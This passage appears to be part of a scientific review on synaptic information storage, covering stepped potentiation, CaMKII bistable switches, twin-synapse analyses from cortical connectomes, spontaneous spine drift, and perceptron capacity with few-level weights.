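| Temperature | Mostly 23–26 °C | 32–33 °C |
| Synapses selected | Any with a stable minimal response | Release probability between 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Potentiation protocol | Slow stimulation with the cell held at 0 millivolts | Rapid bursts, or stimuli paired with spikes |
| Time of measurement | 1–21 minutes after the jump | 20–60 minutes after the protocol, in the example shown |

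*Pre- and postsynaptically expressed spike-timing-dependent plasticity contribute differentially to neuronal learning* attributes much of the older dispute about where potentiation occurs to differences in age, protocol and brain region. Age is an unlikely explanation here because the animals' ages overlap, although the cultured slices had matured for another one to three weeks. Age matters more when comparing these recordings with electron microscopy, because the count of 26 sizes came from adult rats.

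The choice of protocol and synapses could strongly affect whether change looks stepped or gradual. Holding a cell at 0 millivolts is a strong, artificial stimulus that may drive a synapse to the end of its range, whereas milder activity might leave it at an intermediate strength. The optical method excludes synapses with very low or very high release probabilities so that there is room for change in either direction. If two-state synapses have release probabilities below 0.3 in one state and above 0.7 in the other, this rule would exclude them.

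Minimal stimulation may also fail to isolate a single synapse. O'Connor and colleagues say that a CA3 cell typically contacts a CA1 cell only once. MacDougall and Fine counter that one axon can make several contacts, and both papers cite the same 1993 microscopy study. The twin synapses in CA1 are examples. O'Connor and colleagues argue that extra synapses would not undermine their main result, because a sudden jump in the total response still requires a sudden change in at least one synapse.

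Other experimenters have avoided the problem by using a laser to release glutamate at a single visible spine. Potentiation again developed in a step, less than a minute after a single pairing of glutamate release with a brief voltage change. This supports the existence of jumps, but it tests only the receiving side, because the laser replaces the axon. The result also conflicts with a purely presynaptic account. *Expression of NMDA receptor-dependent LTP in the hippocampus* notes that potentiated spines became more sensitive to glutamate in laser experiments.

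Silent synapses could account for some of the jumps. These synapses lack AMPA receptors, which carry most of the current at −70 millivolts, so they produce no response at that voltage. Potentiation can give them a full set of receptors, as Hayer and Bhalla (2005) explain in *Molecular Switches at the Synapse Emerge from Receptor and Kinase Traffic*. Experimenters using minimal stimulation cannot select a synapse that gives no response, but a silent synapse could share an axon with an active one and switch on during the recording.

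The population data give some evidence of such hidden synapses. The strongest potentiation brought the response to 229% of its starting value and the strongest depression to 65%, a ratio of 3.5, whereas single synapses changed only about twofold. Silent synapses that switched on would widen the population's range, though the different stimulation used in the population experiments could also have contributed.

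### How many strengths the recordings could detect

A jump from 6 to 12 picoamperes is easy to see, but neighbouring sizes in the electron microscopy count differ by only 17%. At O'Connor and colleagues' average release probability of 0.54, random release failures alone give individual responses a coefficient of variation of about 0.92. For a 17% change to be twice its standard error, a recording would need roughly 250 responses before the change and 250 after it, or just over four minutes on each side. About half of the recordings lasted 13 minutes in total and had less than two minutes of baseline, so small changes could have gone unnoticed in them.

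A synapse with ten possible strengths could also move between them in jumps, so sudden changes do not imply that there are only two levels. The best evidence against intermediate levels comes from eight synapses that O'Connor and colleagues both strengthened and weakened. If these had started in the middle of their range, the second jump should usually have been larger than the first, but it was clearly larger in only three. This makes it unlikely that most synapses start at an intermediate strength, but eight synapses are too few to rule out a level that synapses occupy only occasionally.

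The two strengths also varied from synapse to synapse, so a population of two-state synapses could have a wide, continuous spread of strengths, and a microscopist measuring them would find many more than two sizes. This could reconcile the jumps with the 26 sizes in CA1, or with the two broad size classes that other researchers have found in the cortex. But it does not explain why twin synapses match so closely. If each synapse has its own pair of levels, something must set those levels almost identically in both twins, across a 60-fold range of sizes. Slower processes might set them, and O'Connor and colleagues suggest that change may become more continuous over longer periods.

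They describe each jump as one bit of information per plasticity decision, but a synapse whose upper and lower levels also shift over days could store more than one bit. Synapses of equal strength may also differ in hidden state, which some mathematical models use to protect old memories. The depression protocol weakened seven of the ten potentiated synapses but not the other three.

### How molecules could form a switch

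Proteins at a synapse last from minutes to days, while memories can last for years. *Synaptic memory and CaMKII* points out that memories also survive when drugs or cooling silence the brain, so they cannot depend on continuous electrical activity. Theorists proposed that a protein made of several subunits could maintain a memory if its subunits kept modifying one another. CaMKII, the enzyme that accumulates calcium signals in spines, turned out to have this ability.

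CaMKII usually has 12 subunits arranged in two rings. Calcium, acting through a protein called calmodulin, activates a subunit, which can then attach a phosphate group to an active neighbour. The phosphate keeps that neighbour active after the calcium has gone. Another enzyme, PP1, removes the phosphates. If phosphorylated subunits add phosphates to other subunits faster than PP1 removes them, newly made subunits become phosphorylated too, and the phosphorylated state can outlast the original molecules.

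A simplified equation shows how this feedback produces two stable states. Let x be the fraction of subunits with a phosphate, and suppose that it changes at the rate

x²(1 − x) − 0.16x

The first term represents phosphorylation, which speeds up as x grows and slows when few bare subunits remain. The second represents the phosphatase removing phosphate groups. The two terms balance at x = 0, 0.2 and 0.8. Removal is faster at x = 0.1, so x falls to 0, but phosphorylation is faster at x = 0.5, so x rises to 0.8. The value 0.2 is a threshold, and a pulse of calcium that pushes x above it flips the switch permanently. The upper state disappears if the removal coefficient exceeds 0.25.

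More realistic models behave similarly. The model in *STDP in a Bistable Synapse Model Based on CaMKII* (Graupner and Brunel, 2007) has two stable states at resting calcium levels, and high calcium moves it from the lower to the upper one. But *The Stability of a Stochastic CaMKII Switch* reports that the long-run ratio of PP1 to CaMKII has to stay within a narrow range. Random events also matter, because a typical spine contains few copies of many molecules. Hayer and Bhalla estimate that it has about five free calcium ions.

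A second switch can add a third state. *Coupled phosphatase and kinase switches produce the tristability required for long-term potentiation* (Pi and Lisman, 2008) combines CaMKII with another phosphatase, PP2A, which can keep itself active by removing its own phosphates. CaMKII activity is high after potentiation, PP2A activity is high after depression, and both are low in the basal state. Each enzyme counteracts the other, so there is no fourth state in which both are highly active.

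Hayer and Bhalla instead paired the CaMKII switch with one based on AMPA receptors. In their simulations, a synapse with enough receptors tends to insert more, and one with few tends to stay that way. The two switches flip together when they are tightly linked, but the synapse has several stable states when they are nearly independent.

In principle, n independent two-state switches allow 2ⁿ combinations, so five would allow 32, more than the 26 sizes in CA1. But for every combination to give a different strength, each switch would have to change the strength by a different amount, for example 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units. Five switches with equal effects would give only six strengths.

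### Tests of the CaMKII switch

The switch hypothesis predicts that briefly blocking CaMKII should erase an established potentiation, which should not return when the blocker is gone. *Memories of John Lisman* recounts an attempt at this experiment in the 1990s, in which an inhibitor infused into single cells failed to reverse potentiation. *Synaptic memory requires CaMKII* reports later experiments with other inhibitors, which did find that potentiation depends on the enzyme.

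*CaMKII autophosphorylation is the only enzymatic event required for synaptic memory* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) came closest to the predicted result. A brief dose of an inhibitor weakened synaptic responses, and the responses did not recover after the researchers washed the inhibitor out. When phosphatase blockers were also present, the responses returned to their original level. The researchers conclude that the inhibitor detaches CaMKII from GluN2B, a part of the NMDA receptor, and that phosphatases then remove CaMKII's phosphates before it can reattach. A mutant CaMKII that was locked in its open shape but could not phosphorylate anything still roughly tripled synaptic responses. Phosphates may therefore matter mainly because they keep the enzyme attached.

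Permanent erasure is consistent with a switch, but these recordings combined the responses of many synapses. The total would look the same whether each synapse lost one all-or-none unit of strength or an amount that depended on how much CaMKII it had bound.

The role of CaMKII in long-term storage is still disputed. Bayer and Giese (2024), in *A revised view of the role of CaMKII in learning and memory*, argue that its self-phosphorylation helps trigger plasticity but is not the molecular basis of long-term memory. In *A spatial model of autophosphorylation of CaMKII* (2025), Bartol, Ordyan and colleagues simulated the enzyme in a realistic spine and found no sign of a CaMKII–PP1 switch that outlasts the turnover of its molecules. They add that an earlier model produced such a switch only with protein concentrations that do not match those measured in spines.

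Their simulation covers only the first 10 to 20 seconds of activation and leaves out CaMKII's binding to GluN2B. This omission could be important, because *Protection of α-CaMKII from Dephosphorylation by GluN2B Subunit of NMDA Receptor* found in test-tube experiments that a piece of GluN2B helps CaMKII keep its phosphates in the presence of PP1. A switch that depends on this binding is therefore still possible, even if CaMKII and PP1 cannot form one alone.

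## Wiring maps and time-lapse imaging: learned differences and drift

If synapses switch between two strengths, as some hippocampal recordings suggest, their sizes might fall into two groups in a large sample. Earlier studies of the cortex found a smooth spread instead. Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, found two overlapping groups when they restricted the sample to synapses between cells of a single type. Their sample included twin synapses, so they could also work out which part of a synapse's size its twin shares.

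Other researchers image the same living synapses over several days, and they find that sizes keep changing even in silent cells.

### Two size classes in the visual cortex

Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped a block of primary visual cortex from a 36-day-old mouse. The block measured 250 by 140 by 90 micrometres, about 17,500 times the volume of the CA1 block. Software traced the cells through the images, and people spent about 1,300 hours correcting its mistakes. The finished map covers 334 pyramidal cells, all in layers 2 and 3. Pyramidal cells are the main excitatory cells of the cortex.

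These cells contact one another through 1,960 synapses. Most connections, meaning all the synapses from one cell onto another, consist of a single synapse.

| Synapses in the connection | Number of connections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,546 | 89.1% |
| 2 | 160 | 9.2% |
| 3 | 24 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.1% |

About 11% of connections therefore have more than one synapse. This is a lower limit, because two cells could also meet outside the block.

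The spine heads varied more than 100-fold in volume. In earlier cortical samples, the logarithms of the volumes roughly followed a single bell curve. In this sample, the distribution had a shoulder on its right side, and a sum of two bell curves fitted the data far better than one (p < 10⁻³⁹).

In the two-curve model, the logarithm of a synapse's volume is the sum of a binary variable, which puts the synapse in a small or a large class, and a continuous variable, which accounts for variation around the class average. The class averages were −1.42 and −0.77 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or 0.038 and 0.17 cubic micrometres, so a typical large synapse has about 4.5 times the volume of a typical small one. About 77% of the synapses belong to the small class, though some of them are bigger than some synapses in the large class.

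A good fit with two curves doesn't prove two separate groups exist. The sum of two bell curves can have a single peak, and the second curve may only be fitting an irregularity in the data. Dorkenwald and colleagues therefore tested the 320 synapses in two-synapse connections and found that the best two-peaked model fit better than the best one-peaked model, with p = 0.0425, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

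That is modest evidence, and the 320 synapses come in pairs that resemble each other, so they provide fewer than 320 independent observations. Dorkenwald and colleagues report stronger evidence for two peaks when they average the logarithms of each pair's volumes, which separates the peaks more clearly.

Haruo Kasai, who reviewed Dorkenwald and colleagues' paper for the journal, pointed out that the two peaks show up only on a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, the large class spreads over such a wide range of volumes that it looks like a long tail.

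The two peaks also disappeared when the researchers sampled all excitatory synapses onto the same kind of cell, including those from axons that originate outside the block. Most axons that contact these 334 cells come from outside the block, so nobody knows what type of cell they belong to. The researchers think these axons come from several cell types, each with its own distribution of synapse sizes, and that mixing them blurs the peaks. Kasai suggested that groups of cells that work closely together may form more often within the block than between distant areas. The evidence for two classes therefore concerns one type of connection in one mouse.

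### The part of size that twins share

The paired synapses in CA1 were within a few micrometres of each other on the same dendrite, where a shared supply of materials might have kept them alike. The cortical pairs only had to connect the same two cells. Half of these pairs were more than 46.5 micrometres apart, and some were more than 100 micrometres apart on different branches.

Dorkenwald and colleagues fitted the two-class model to both twins at once. The last column below gives the shares expected if the twins' classes were independent.

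| Classes of the twins | Share in the fitted model | Share if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both small | 49% | 33% |
| One small, one large | 18% | 49% |
| Both large | 33% | 18% |

The correlation between the twins' classes, called phi, was 0.637. It would be 0 if the classes were unrelated and 1 if twins always belonged to the same class.

The researchers found no significant correlation between twins in the continuous part, which is what remains after subtracting the class average from each synapse. A sample of 160 pairs could easily miss a correlation below about 0.15, so twins may share a little of this part, but most of it is evidently specific to each synapse. In the fitted model, the larger of two twins in the same class typically has 1.6 to 1.7 times the volume of the smaller, compared with 1.18 times in CA1.

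Signals that spread between neighbouring synapses can't easily explain the match in class. Such spread would have made the nearer pairs more alike, but the correlation (phi) was 0.53 for the nearer half of the pairs and 0.75 for the more distant half. Synapses that shared only the sending cell or only the receiving cell showed almost no correlation. The match therefore depends on both cells, as expected if their joint activity determines the class.

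Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that activity sets the binary part of a synapse's size and that spontaneous fluctuation produces much of the continuous part. The binary part might come from a molecular switch, or learning might push synapses towards an upper or lower limit without one. The researchers lean towards a switch because they don't see how the alternative would make twins agree so often on class while leaving the remaining variation in their sizes uncorrelated. They call this argument tentative, and one of the journal's reviewers stressed that a statistical fit to observed sizes cannot establish a mechanism.

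The continuous part might also contain learned information. A public reviewer of *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* asked whether precise plasticity could operate throughout. Dorkenwald and colleagues allow for a version of this, in which activity signals confined to one stretch of a branch change the synapses there. Twin synapses far apart would then store different information, and comparing them would miss part of what each had stored.

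### From a correlation to bits

The overall correlation between the twins' spine volumes was r = 0.418. In the Gaussian model used earlier for CA1, the part of log volume that twins share accounts for a fraction r of the variance, and noise for the remaining 1 − r. A synapse's size then holds

I = ½·log₂(1 / (1 − r)) = ½·log₂(1 / 0.582) ≈ 0.39 bits

about the shared part.

This estimate is an illustration, not a measurement of memory. It treats the shared part as the learned part and assumes equal noise in both twins. If certain kinds of cells form large synapses regardless of experience, some of the shared part was never learned and the result is too high. If each twin also learns from local signals, the result is too low.

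The formula requires a correlation between logarithms of volume. Dorkenwald and colleagues took logarithms before modelling, and their fitted model implies a correlation of 0.417 between log volumes, so the reported 0.418 was almost certainly calculated from log volumes too.

The Gaussian assumption doesn't suit a population with two classes, but a calculation based on classes gives a similar answer. If the shared history assigns both twins to the same class, and each twin independently ends up in the wrong class about one time in ten, the result matches the observed phi. Each synapse's class then carries about 0.5 bits about the assignment. Even if twins always agreed, the class could carry at most 1 bit.

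Both results are far below the 4.7 bits from CA1, partly because cortical twins match less closely and partly because the CA1 figure measures a different quantity.

| | CA1 | Layer 2/3 of visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Typical volume ratio of larger to smaller twin | 1.18 | about 1.8 |
| Levels by the 2015 formula | 26 (4.7 bits) | about 10 (3.3 bits) |
| Information about the shared part | about 2.3 bits | about 0.4 bits |

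The cortical ratio in the table comes from the fitted model and includes twins in different classes. The level count assumes a 100-fold range of volumes. Moving from CA1 to the cortex lowers the 2015 formula's result by only 1.4 bits. Changing the measure causes the larger drop, because the formula yields several bits even when twins have little in common.

### Twins in other cortical maps

Twin synapses also resemble each other only weakly in other maps of the mouse cortex. In *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling*, Dvorkin and Ziv (2016) analysed 124 pairs of synapses from a published map. In each pair, both synapses joined the same axon to the same dendrite. The areas of their receptor-bearing patches had a correlation of 0.23, which would correspond to about 0.2 bits if the logarithms of the areas were equally correlated.

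Dvorkin and Ziv cite the CA1 twins as further evidence of poor matching and say that the twins' volumes differed about twofold on average. Bartol and colleagues reported an 18% difference in the median pair, which is hard to reconcile with a twofold average, so CA1 still looks like an exception.

In *Dense connectomic reconstruction in layer 4 of the somatosensory cortex*, Motta, Berning and colleagues (2019) compared a much larger sample of 5,290 pairs of twins, measuring size by the area of contact between axon and spine. They reasoned that twins should end up alike in size, both large if potentiation drove them to their maximum and both small if depression drove them to their minimum.

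Between 16 and 20% of the pairs were large and alike, and 15 to 19% were small and alike. Many synapses paired at random were too, so the excess over chance was only 3.6 to 3.9% of all pairs for large twins and 3.0 to 3.4% for small ones. When Motta and colleagues separated the connections by cell type, at most about 10 to 20% of pairs were consistent with either kind of saturated change. This is not an upper limit on learning in general, because twins that had strengthened only partway could still differ in size.

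The MICrONS project has since mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. According to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025), the map contains more than 200,000 cells and 0.5 billion synapses, and the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons in the living mouse. The map could provide twins from many more types of connection than the layer 2/3 study could examine.

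*Heterogeneous and higher-order cortical connectivity undergirds efficient, robust, and reliable neural codes* reports 610,261 synapses in 520,477 connections between excitatory cells in the MICrONS map, or 1.17 per connection. The layer 2/3 map has 1.13 per connection. At most about 17% of the MICrONS connections can have more than one synapse, which would be the share if each of those had exactly two. Most connected pairs of excitatory cells in these maps therefore have no second synapse to compensate for errors in the first.

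Tracing errors are a serious problem when researchers look for connections with many synapses, because the software sometimes joins pieces of different cells and makes two cells appear to share more synapses than they do. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) reports that the original MICrONS reconstruction had more than 10,000 cell pairs with four or more synapses, and that automated proofreading attributed about 97% of them to such errors. A study of twins in the full map would need proofreading to avoid comparing synapses that belong to different cells.

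The MICrONS recordings are also relevant to the information a network can store in which neurons connect to each other. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025) found that neurons with similar responses to natural videos were more likely to connect, both within and between visual areas. Some of this wiring may result from development and some from learning, and a single map can't separate the two.

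### Synapses that change size in silence

*Long-Term Relationships between Synaptic Tenacity, Synaptic Remodeling, and Network Activity* followed synapses between cultured rat neurons for days. The distribution of sizes stayed almost constant, but most synapses changed considerably in size. Large ones tended to shrink and small ones to grow. The changes continued after the researchers blocked the network's activity.

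*Intrinsic Spine Dynamics Are Critical for Recurrent Network Learning in Models* gives a formula for this drift, based on earlier measurements in hippocampal slices. Drugs had silenced the cells and blocked the main routes to plasticity. The standard deviation of the change in a spine's volume after one day was roughly

0.2·V + 0.01

where V is the volume in cubic micrometres. For a spine of 0.17, the average of the large class in the visual cortex, this gives 0.044, or 26% of the volume. For a spine of 0.038, the average of the small class, it gives 0.018, or 46%. Random changes accumulate with the square root of time, so four days of drift would be about twice as large as one day's.

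Neighbouring levels in the CA1 count are 17% apart. At the rate in the formula, about half of the spines with a volume of 0.17 would drift by more than one level within a day.

The slices came from young animals, but adult brains show similar drift. *In Vivo Volume Dynamics of Dendritic Spines in the Neocortex* followed spines in the visual cortex of living adult mice. The spines' volumes fluctuated about as much as those in young hippocampal tissue, although small spines were steadier than expected from the hippocampal data.

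This drift needs no special cause. *Synaptic Size Dynamics as an Effectively Stochastic Process* treats a synapse's size as the combined result of many microscopic processes that together look random. Random drift can also create the wide spread of sizes that some researchers count as storage. If larger spines drift by larger amounts, as in the slice formula, and nothing else acts on them, their sizes settle into a skewed distribution, with many small spines and a few very large ones.

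Experimental evidence also supports this. *Skewed distribution of spines is independent of presynaptic transmitter release* reports that the skewed distribution arises even without transmitter release or synaptic plasticity.

### Dividing change between history and spontaneous processes

Dvorkin and Ziv estimated how much of the change in synapse size comes from each synapse's own history of activity. They grew rat cortical neurons in a dish and attached a fluorescent tag to PSD-95, a scaffold protein whose amount reflects the size of the patch that holds the synapse's receptors. They measured the same synapses every 30 to 60 minutes for two days.

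For each synapse, they divided the difference between its highest and lowest brightness by its average brightness. The result averaged 37%. After they silenced the network with tetrodotoxin, a drug that blocks nerve impulses, it was still 23 to 24%, nearly two-thirds as large. Silencing a network also makes synapses grow and alters how they fluctuate, so this does not mean that two-thirds of normal change is spontaneous.

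Twins provided a better test because, if activity alone determined changes in size, they should grow and shrink together, while synapses from different axons should change more independently. But neurons in a dish tend to fire in network-wide bursts, which give all synapses similar histories. Dvorkin and Ziv therefore grew two groups of neurons separated by a barrier with a few narrow channels. Some axons crossed the barrier and formed twins on the far side, where nearly all other synapses came from local cells with partly different activity.

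Changes in twins on the same dendrite had an average correlation of 0.34. Measurement error would have kept this figure below 1 even if the twins had changed identically. To find the highest correlation they could expect to observe, Dvorkin and Ziv varied the brightness of the microscope's laser so that every synapse appeared to change together, and measured a correlation of 0.78.

Changes in synapses with different axons had a correlation of only 0.06 in the experiments without a barrier. Dvorkin and Ziv attributed this to processes that affect the whole receiving cell, and divided the maximum of 0.78 into three parts:

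| Source of change | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Particular history of activity | (0.34 − 0.06) / 0.78 | 36% |
| Processes across the whole cell | 0.06 / 0.78 | 8% |
| Spontaneous change at each synapse | (0.78 − 0.34) / 0.78 | 56% |

They round these shares to 40%, 10% and 50%. They estimate that activity history contributes about 0.7 times as much change as spontaneous processes.

The figure for history is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate, because it combines the highest correlation for twins with the lowest for other synapses, which came from a different experiment. In the experiment that produced the 0.34, synapses with different axons had a correlation of 0.18, which would reduce the share for history to about 21%. But 21% may be too low, because some bursts crossed the barrier and gave those synapses partly similar histories. The estimate of spontaneous change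 stays at 56%, since it depends only on the twins and the measured maximum.

Neurotransmitter release could have differed between twin synapses even though they received the same spikes. Some of the change counted as spontaneous would then reflect differences in activity. Dvorkin and Ziv consider this unlikely to explain much, partly because change continued in silent networks. The cultures also lacked neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that help control learning in an intact brain and might strengthen the effect of activity at important moments.

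Even so, twins in the dish resembled each other about as much as twins in the mouse cortex. The correlation between their sizes was 0.23 at a single moment and 0.25 when Dvorkin and Ziv averaged each synapse's size over 24 hours. Brief jitter therefore explains little of the mismatch. The rest lasts at least a day, so a cell could not remove it by averaging a synapse's signals over that time.

### How many bits survive drift

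Drift reduces the information a synapse keeps about the size learning gave it. As an example of how quickly this could happen, suppose that learning sets every synapse's size perfectly, and that the natural logarithm of volume has a standard deviation of 0.9 across synapses, about the spread among the cortical twins. Suppose also that each day adds random drift with a standard deviation of 0.3, the value the slice formula gives for a spine of 0.1 cubic micrometres, and that a pull towards the average keeps the overall spread constant. Such a pull is consistent with the tendency of large synapses to shrink and small ones to grow.

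New noise then replaces (0.3 / 0.9)², or one-ninth, of the variance each day. After t days, a fraction (8/9)^t of the variance still comes from the original size, and the information that remains is

I = ½·log₂(1 / (1 − (8/9)^t))

| Days since learning | Variance from the original size | Information remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 1.6 bits |
| 7 | 44% | 0.4 bits |
| 14 | 19% | 0.15 bits |
| 30 | 3% | 0.02 bits |

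The exact times could be wrong by a large factor because they combine cortical sizes with a drift rate from hippocampal slices. But the example shows why the number of sizes that can be told apart at one moment is a poor guide to how much information a synapse still holds a month later. Finer initial precision barely helps, because after a day of 30% drift, a synapse set with an error of 8% would be almost indistinguishable from one set perfectly.

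A two-state switch could preserve some information for longer. If molecular feedback holds a synapse in its small or large class, its exact size can drift without changing its class. The synapse would then lose its finer gradations within days but keep up to one bit until the switch flipped. This fits Dorkenwald and colleagues' suggestion that spontaneous fluctuation produces the continuous part of size, but their map shows each synapse at only one moment. A test would follow twins over time to see whether their classes last longer than their exact sizes.

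The brain may also tolerate the loss. In a review of the paper by Dorkenwald and colleagues, Kasai argued that drift is compatible with human memory, because people forget most daily events within a few days to a week and keep others only by recalling them repeatedly. If recall restores the sizes of the synapses involved, the number of bits that last depends on both how precisely the brain can set those sizes and how often it restores them.

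## Mathematical models: how much a neuron can store with few-level weights

Drift may leave a synapse with no more than one lasting bit. How much this limits learning depends on how precise a neuron's weights need to be. Physicists and mathematicians have studied this with the perceptron, a simple model neuron that sorts its inputs into two classes. They find that a perceptron with weights of a few bits can store nearly as much as one with weights of unlimited precision, but suitable coarse weights are much harder to find.

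### The capacity of a perceptron

A perceptron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its N inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. To test how much it can store, theorists choose M input patterns and the correct output for each by tossing coins. The outputs follow no rule, so the perceptron has to memorise them. It can do so if a single set of weights gets all M outputs right.

When N is large, a suitable set of weights almost certainly exists if M/N is below a threshold, called the critical capacity, and almost certainly does not exist if M/N is above it.

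For weights that can be any real number, the capacity is 2 patterns per weight. Thomas Cover proved this in 1965 with a geometric counting argument (recounted in Gong and Li, 2026, *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*). With a threshold of zero, the chance that N weights can store M patterns equals the chance that M − 1 coin tosses give fewer than N heads. For 100 weights, that is 93% with 180 patterns, 50% with 200 and 9% with 220.

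Each output is decided by a coin toss and carries one bit, so the capacity is also the number of bits stored per weight. The perceptron stores only 2 bits per weight, even though each weight is a real number that can have endless digits.

*Learning may need only few bits of synaptic precision* (Baldassi, Gerace and colleagues, 2016) lists the capacities for several kinds of weight. The four values below assume that 0 and 1 (or −1 and +1) are equally common in the patterns and that the threshold is optimal.

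| Weights | Inputs | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Any real number | −1 or +1 | 2 |
| Any non-negative real number | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| −1 or +1 | −1 or +1 | 0.833 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.59 |

A comparison must keep the inputs and the allowed signs the same to isolate the effect of coarse weights. Restricting real-valued weights of either sign to ±1 lowers the capacity from 2 to 0.833, a loss of 58%. Restricting non-negative weights to 0 or 1 lowers it from 1 to 0.59, a loss of 41%. Comparing 0.59 with 2 would exaggerate the effect of coarseness, because forbidding negative weights halves the capacity even at unlimited precision. The rows with non-negative weights are closer to excitatory synapses, and those with both signs are closer to artificial networks.

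A simple count shows why a one-bit weight can't store more than one bit. There are 2^N ways to set N weights to ±1, and any one setting has a 1 in 2 chance of getting each output right. The expected number of settings that get all M outputs right is therefore 2^N / 2^M, which drops below 1 when M exceeds N. The true capacity is lower than one bit per weight because a few unusual collections of patterns have a huge number of solutions, which keeps the average above 1 even when a typical collection has none.

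Krauth and Mézard calculated the value 0.833 in 1989 with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that estimates the typical number of solutions but includes steps nobody had justified mathematically. Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, proved that the capacity is at least the predicted value, and Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, proved that it is at most that value. Both proofs depended on numerical conditions that ordinary computer arithmetic supported but could not guarantee. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, verified these conditions with arithmetic that tracks every rounding error, which completed the proof and placed the capacity between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

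### From two levels to sixteen

In their 2016 paper, Baldassi and colleagues used the replica method to calculate the capacity for weights with L + 1 evenly spaced levels: 0, 1, 2 and so on up to L. For 6 or more levels, their results roughly follow the formula

capacity ≈ 1 − 0.5 / L^0.85

A 4-bit weight has 16 levels, so L is 15. Since 15^0.85 is about 10, the capacity is about 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, or 95% of the limit for non-negative weights of unlimited precision.

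| Levels | Bits per weight | Capacity | Capacity per bit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| 26 | 4.7 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| 256 | 8 | 0.996 | 0.12 |

The first row was calculated directly for two levels, and the others come from the formula. Going from 1 bit to 4 adds 0.36 to the capacity, and going from 4 bits to 8 adds less than 0.05.

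The formula gives a capacity of 0.94 if synapses in CA1 have 13 distinguishable sizes and 0.97 if they have 26, so the difference hardly matters on this measure.

The table also shows that a weight stores less information than it takes to represent. A 4-bit weight stores about 0.95 bits of retrievable information in this task. If only memory mattered, one-bit weights would be the best choice, because 100 bits of memory could store 59 outputs as 100 two-level weights but only 24 as 25 sixteen-level weights. However, the two-level perceptron would need four times as many connections, and in a brain each connection takes up space and uses energy no matter how few levels its strength has.

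Real neurons are silent most of the time, and a neuron can store more patterns when the patterns are sparse. For five-level weights and patterns in which only 10% of inputs and outputs are active, Baldassi and colleagues found that accessible solutions exist up to about 1.6 patterns per weight. Each pattern carries only 0.47 bits, because an output that is silent 90% of the time is easy to predict, so 1.6 patterns per weight amount to about 0.75 bits per weight.

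All these figures describe one neuron with many inputs, a well-chosen threshold and random, unrelated patterns. Among the capacities for discrete weights, only 0.833 has been proved, and the others depend on replica calculations. The later proof of 0.833 gives some reason to trust the replica method, but it doesn't cover weights with more than two levels.

The perceptron also has an advantage over real neurons, because its weights stay fixed and every input arrives. Near capacity, many patterns have totals barely on the correct side of the threshold, so failures of transmitter release would cause errors. Keeping the totals well away from the threshold protects against these errors, but fewer patterns then fit. The formula therefore shows how much capacity a noiseless neuron loses with coarse weights, and a noisy neuron would store less at any precision.

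### Why coarse weights are hard to find

A capacity calculation shows that suitable weights exist, but a brain also has to find them. This is fairly easy with real-valued weights, because the suitable settings form a single region with no dents or holes, and repeated small corrections lead into it. With discrete weights, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a practical time as the number of weights grows.

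Solutions look hard to reach even for ordinary random patterns, not only for hard cases that might be rare. Krauth and Mézard's analysis suggested that typical solutions for ±1 weights are far apart, and other physicists later predicted that each one is isolated. Gong and Li have now proved this for any ratio of patterns to weights at which solutions exist. For almost every solution, changing any set of weights, from a single weight up to a small fixed fraction of the total, makes at least one output wrong.

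Suppose a perceptron with 10,001 weights of ±1, inputs of ±1 and a threshold of zero has correctly stored 5,000 patterns. Each pattern's total is the sum of 10,001 terms of ±1, so it is an odd number, typically around 100 in size. If the totals are spread like those of random patterns, about 80 of them are only 1 away from the threshold. Flipping one weight changes every total by 2, which has an even chance of making the output wrong for each of these 80 patterns. The chance that all 80 outputs stay correct is 1 in 2^80, or about 1 in 10^24.

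Improving the weights one at a time therefore gives no indication that such a solution is close. Simulated annealing, a standard method that sometimes accepts a worse setting to escape a local optimum, takes exponentially longer as the perceptron grows.

### Dense clusters of solutions

Even so, a few simple algorithms had solved the problem quickly in computer experiments. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) explained how. Earlier calculations had counted every solution equally, so the isolated ones dominated. The 2015 calculation gave more weight to solutions with many others nearby, and revealed rare regions extremely dense with solutions. The researchers then started from solutions the algorithms had found and changed one weight at a time, moving only to other solutions. They could get far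 from where they started, so the algorithms had evidently reached these dense regions.

The 2016 paper by Baldassi and colleagues extended the calculation to weights with more levels and found the same result. The dense regions seem to break up above a certain ratio of patterns to weights, and the algorithms fail at about the same ratio.

| Weights | Capacity | Dense regions break up | Highest ratio reached by an algorithm |
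|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or +1 | 0.833 | about 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.59 | about 0.54 | just over 0.5 |

The algorithms therefore reach about 85 to 90% of capacity, and their running time grows almost in proportion to the number of weights. For the multilevel weights that Baldassi and colleagues tested, the dense regions persist up to at least 90% of capacity. They also tried a version of simulated annealing that moves towards weight settings with many solutions nearby. In one trial with 501 five-level weights, this version needed fewer than 10,000 steps, compared with more than a million for ordinary simulated annealing, although each step involved more computation.

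Dense regions also seem to help with patterns that follow a rule. When another perceptron supplied the correct outputs, solutions from dense regions made fewer errors on new patterns than typical solutions. The 2015 paper also tested a multilayer network with about 10 million binary weights on a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The network learned all its training images and misclassified 1.25% of new ones, so the result is not confined to a single neuron with random inputs, though digit recognition is easy by current standards.

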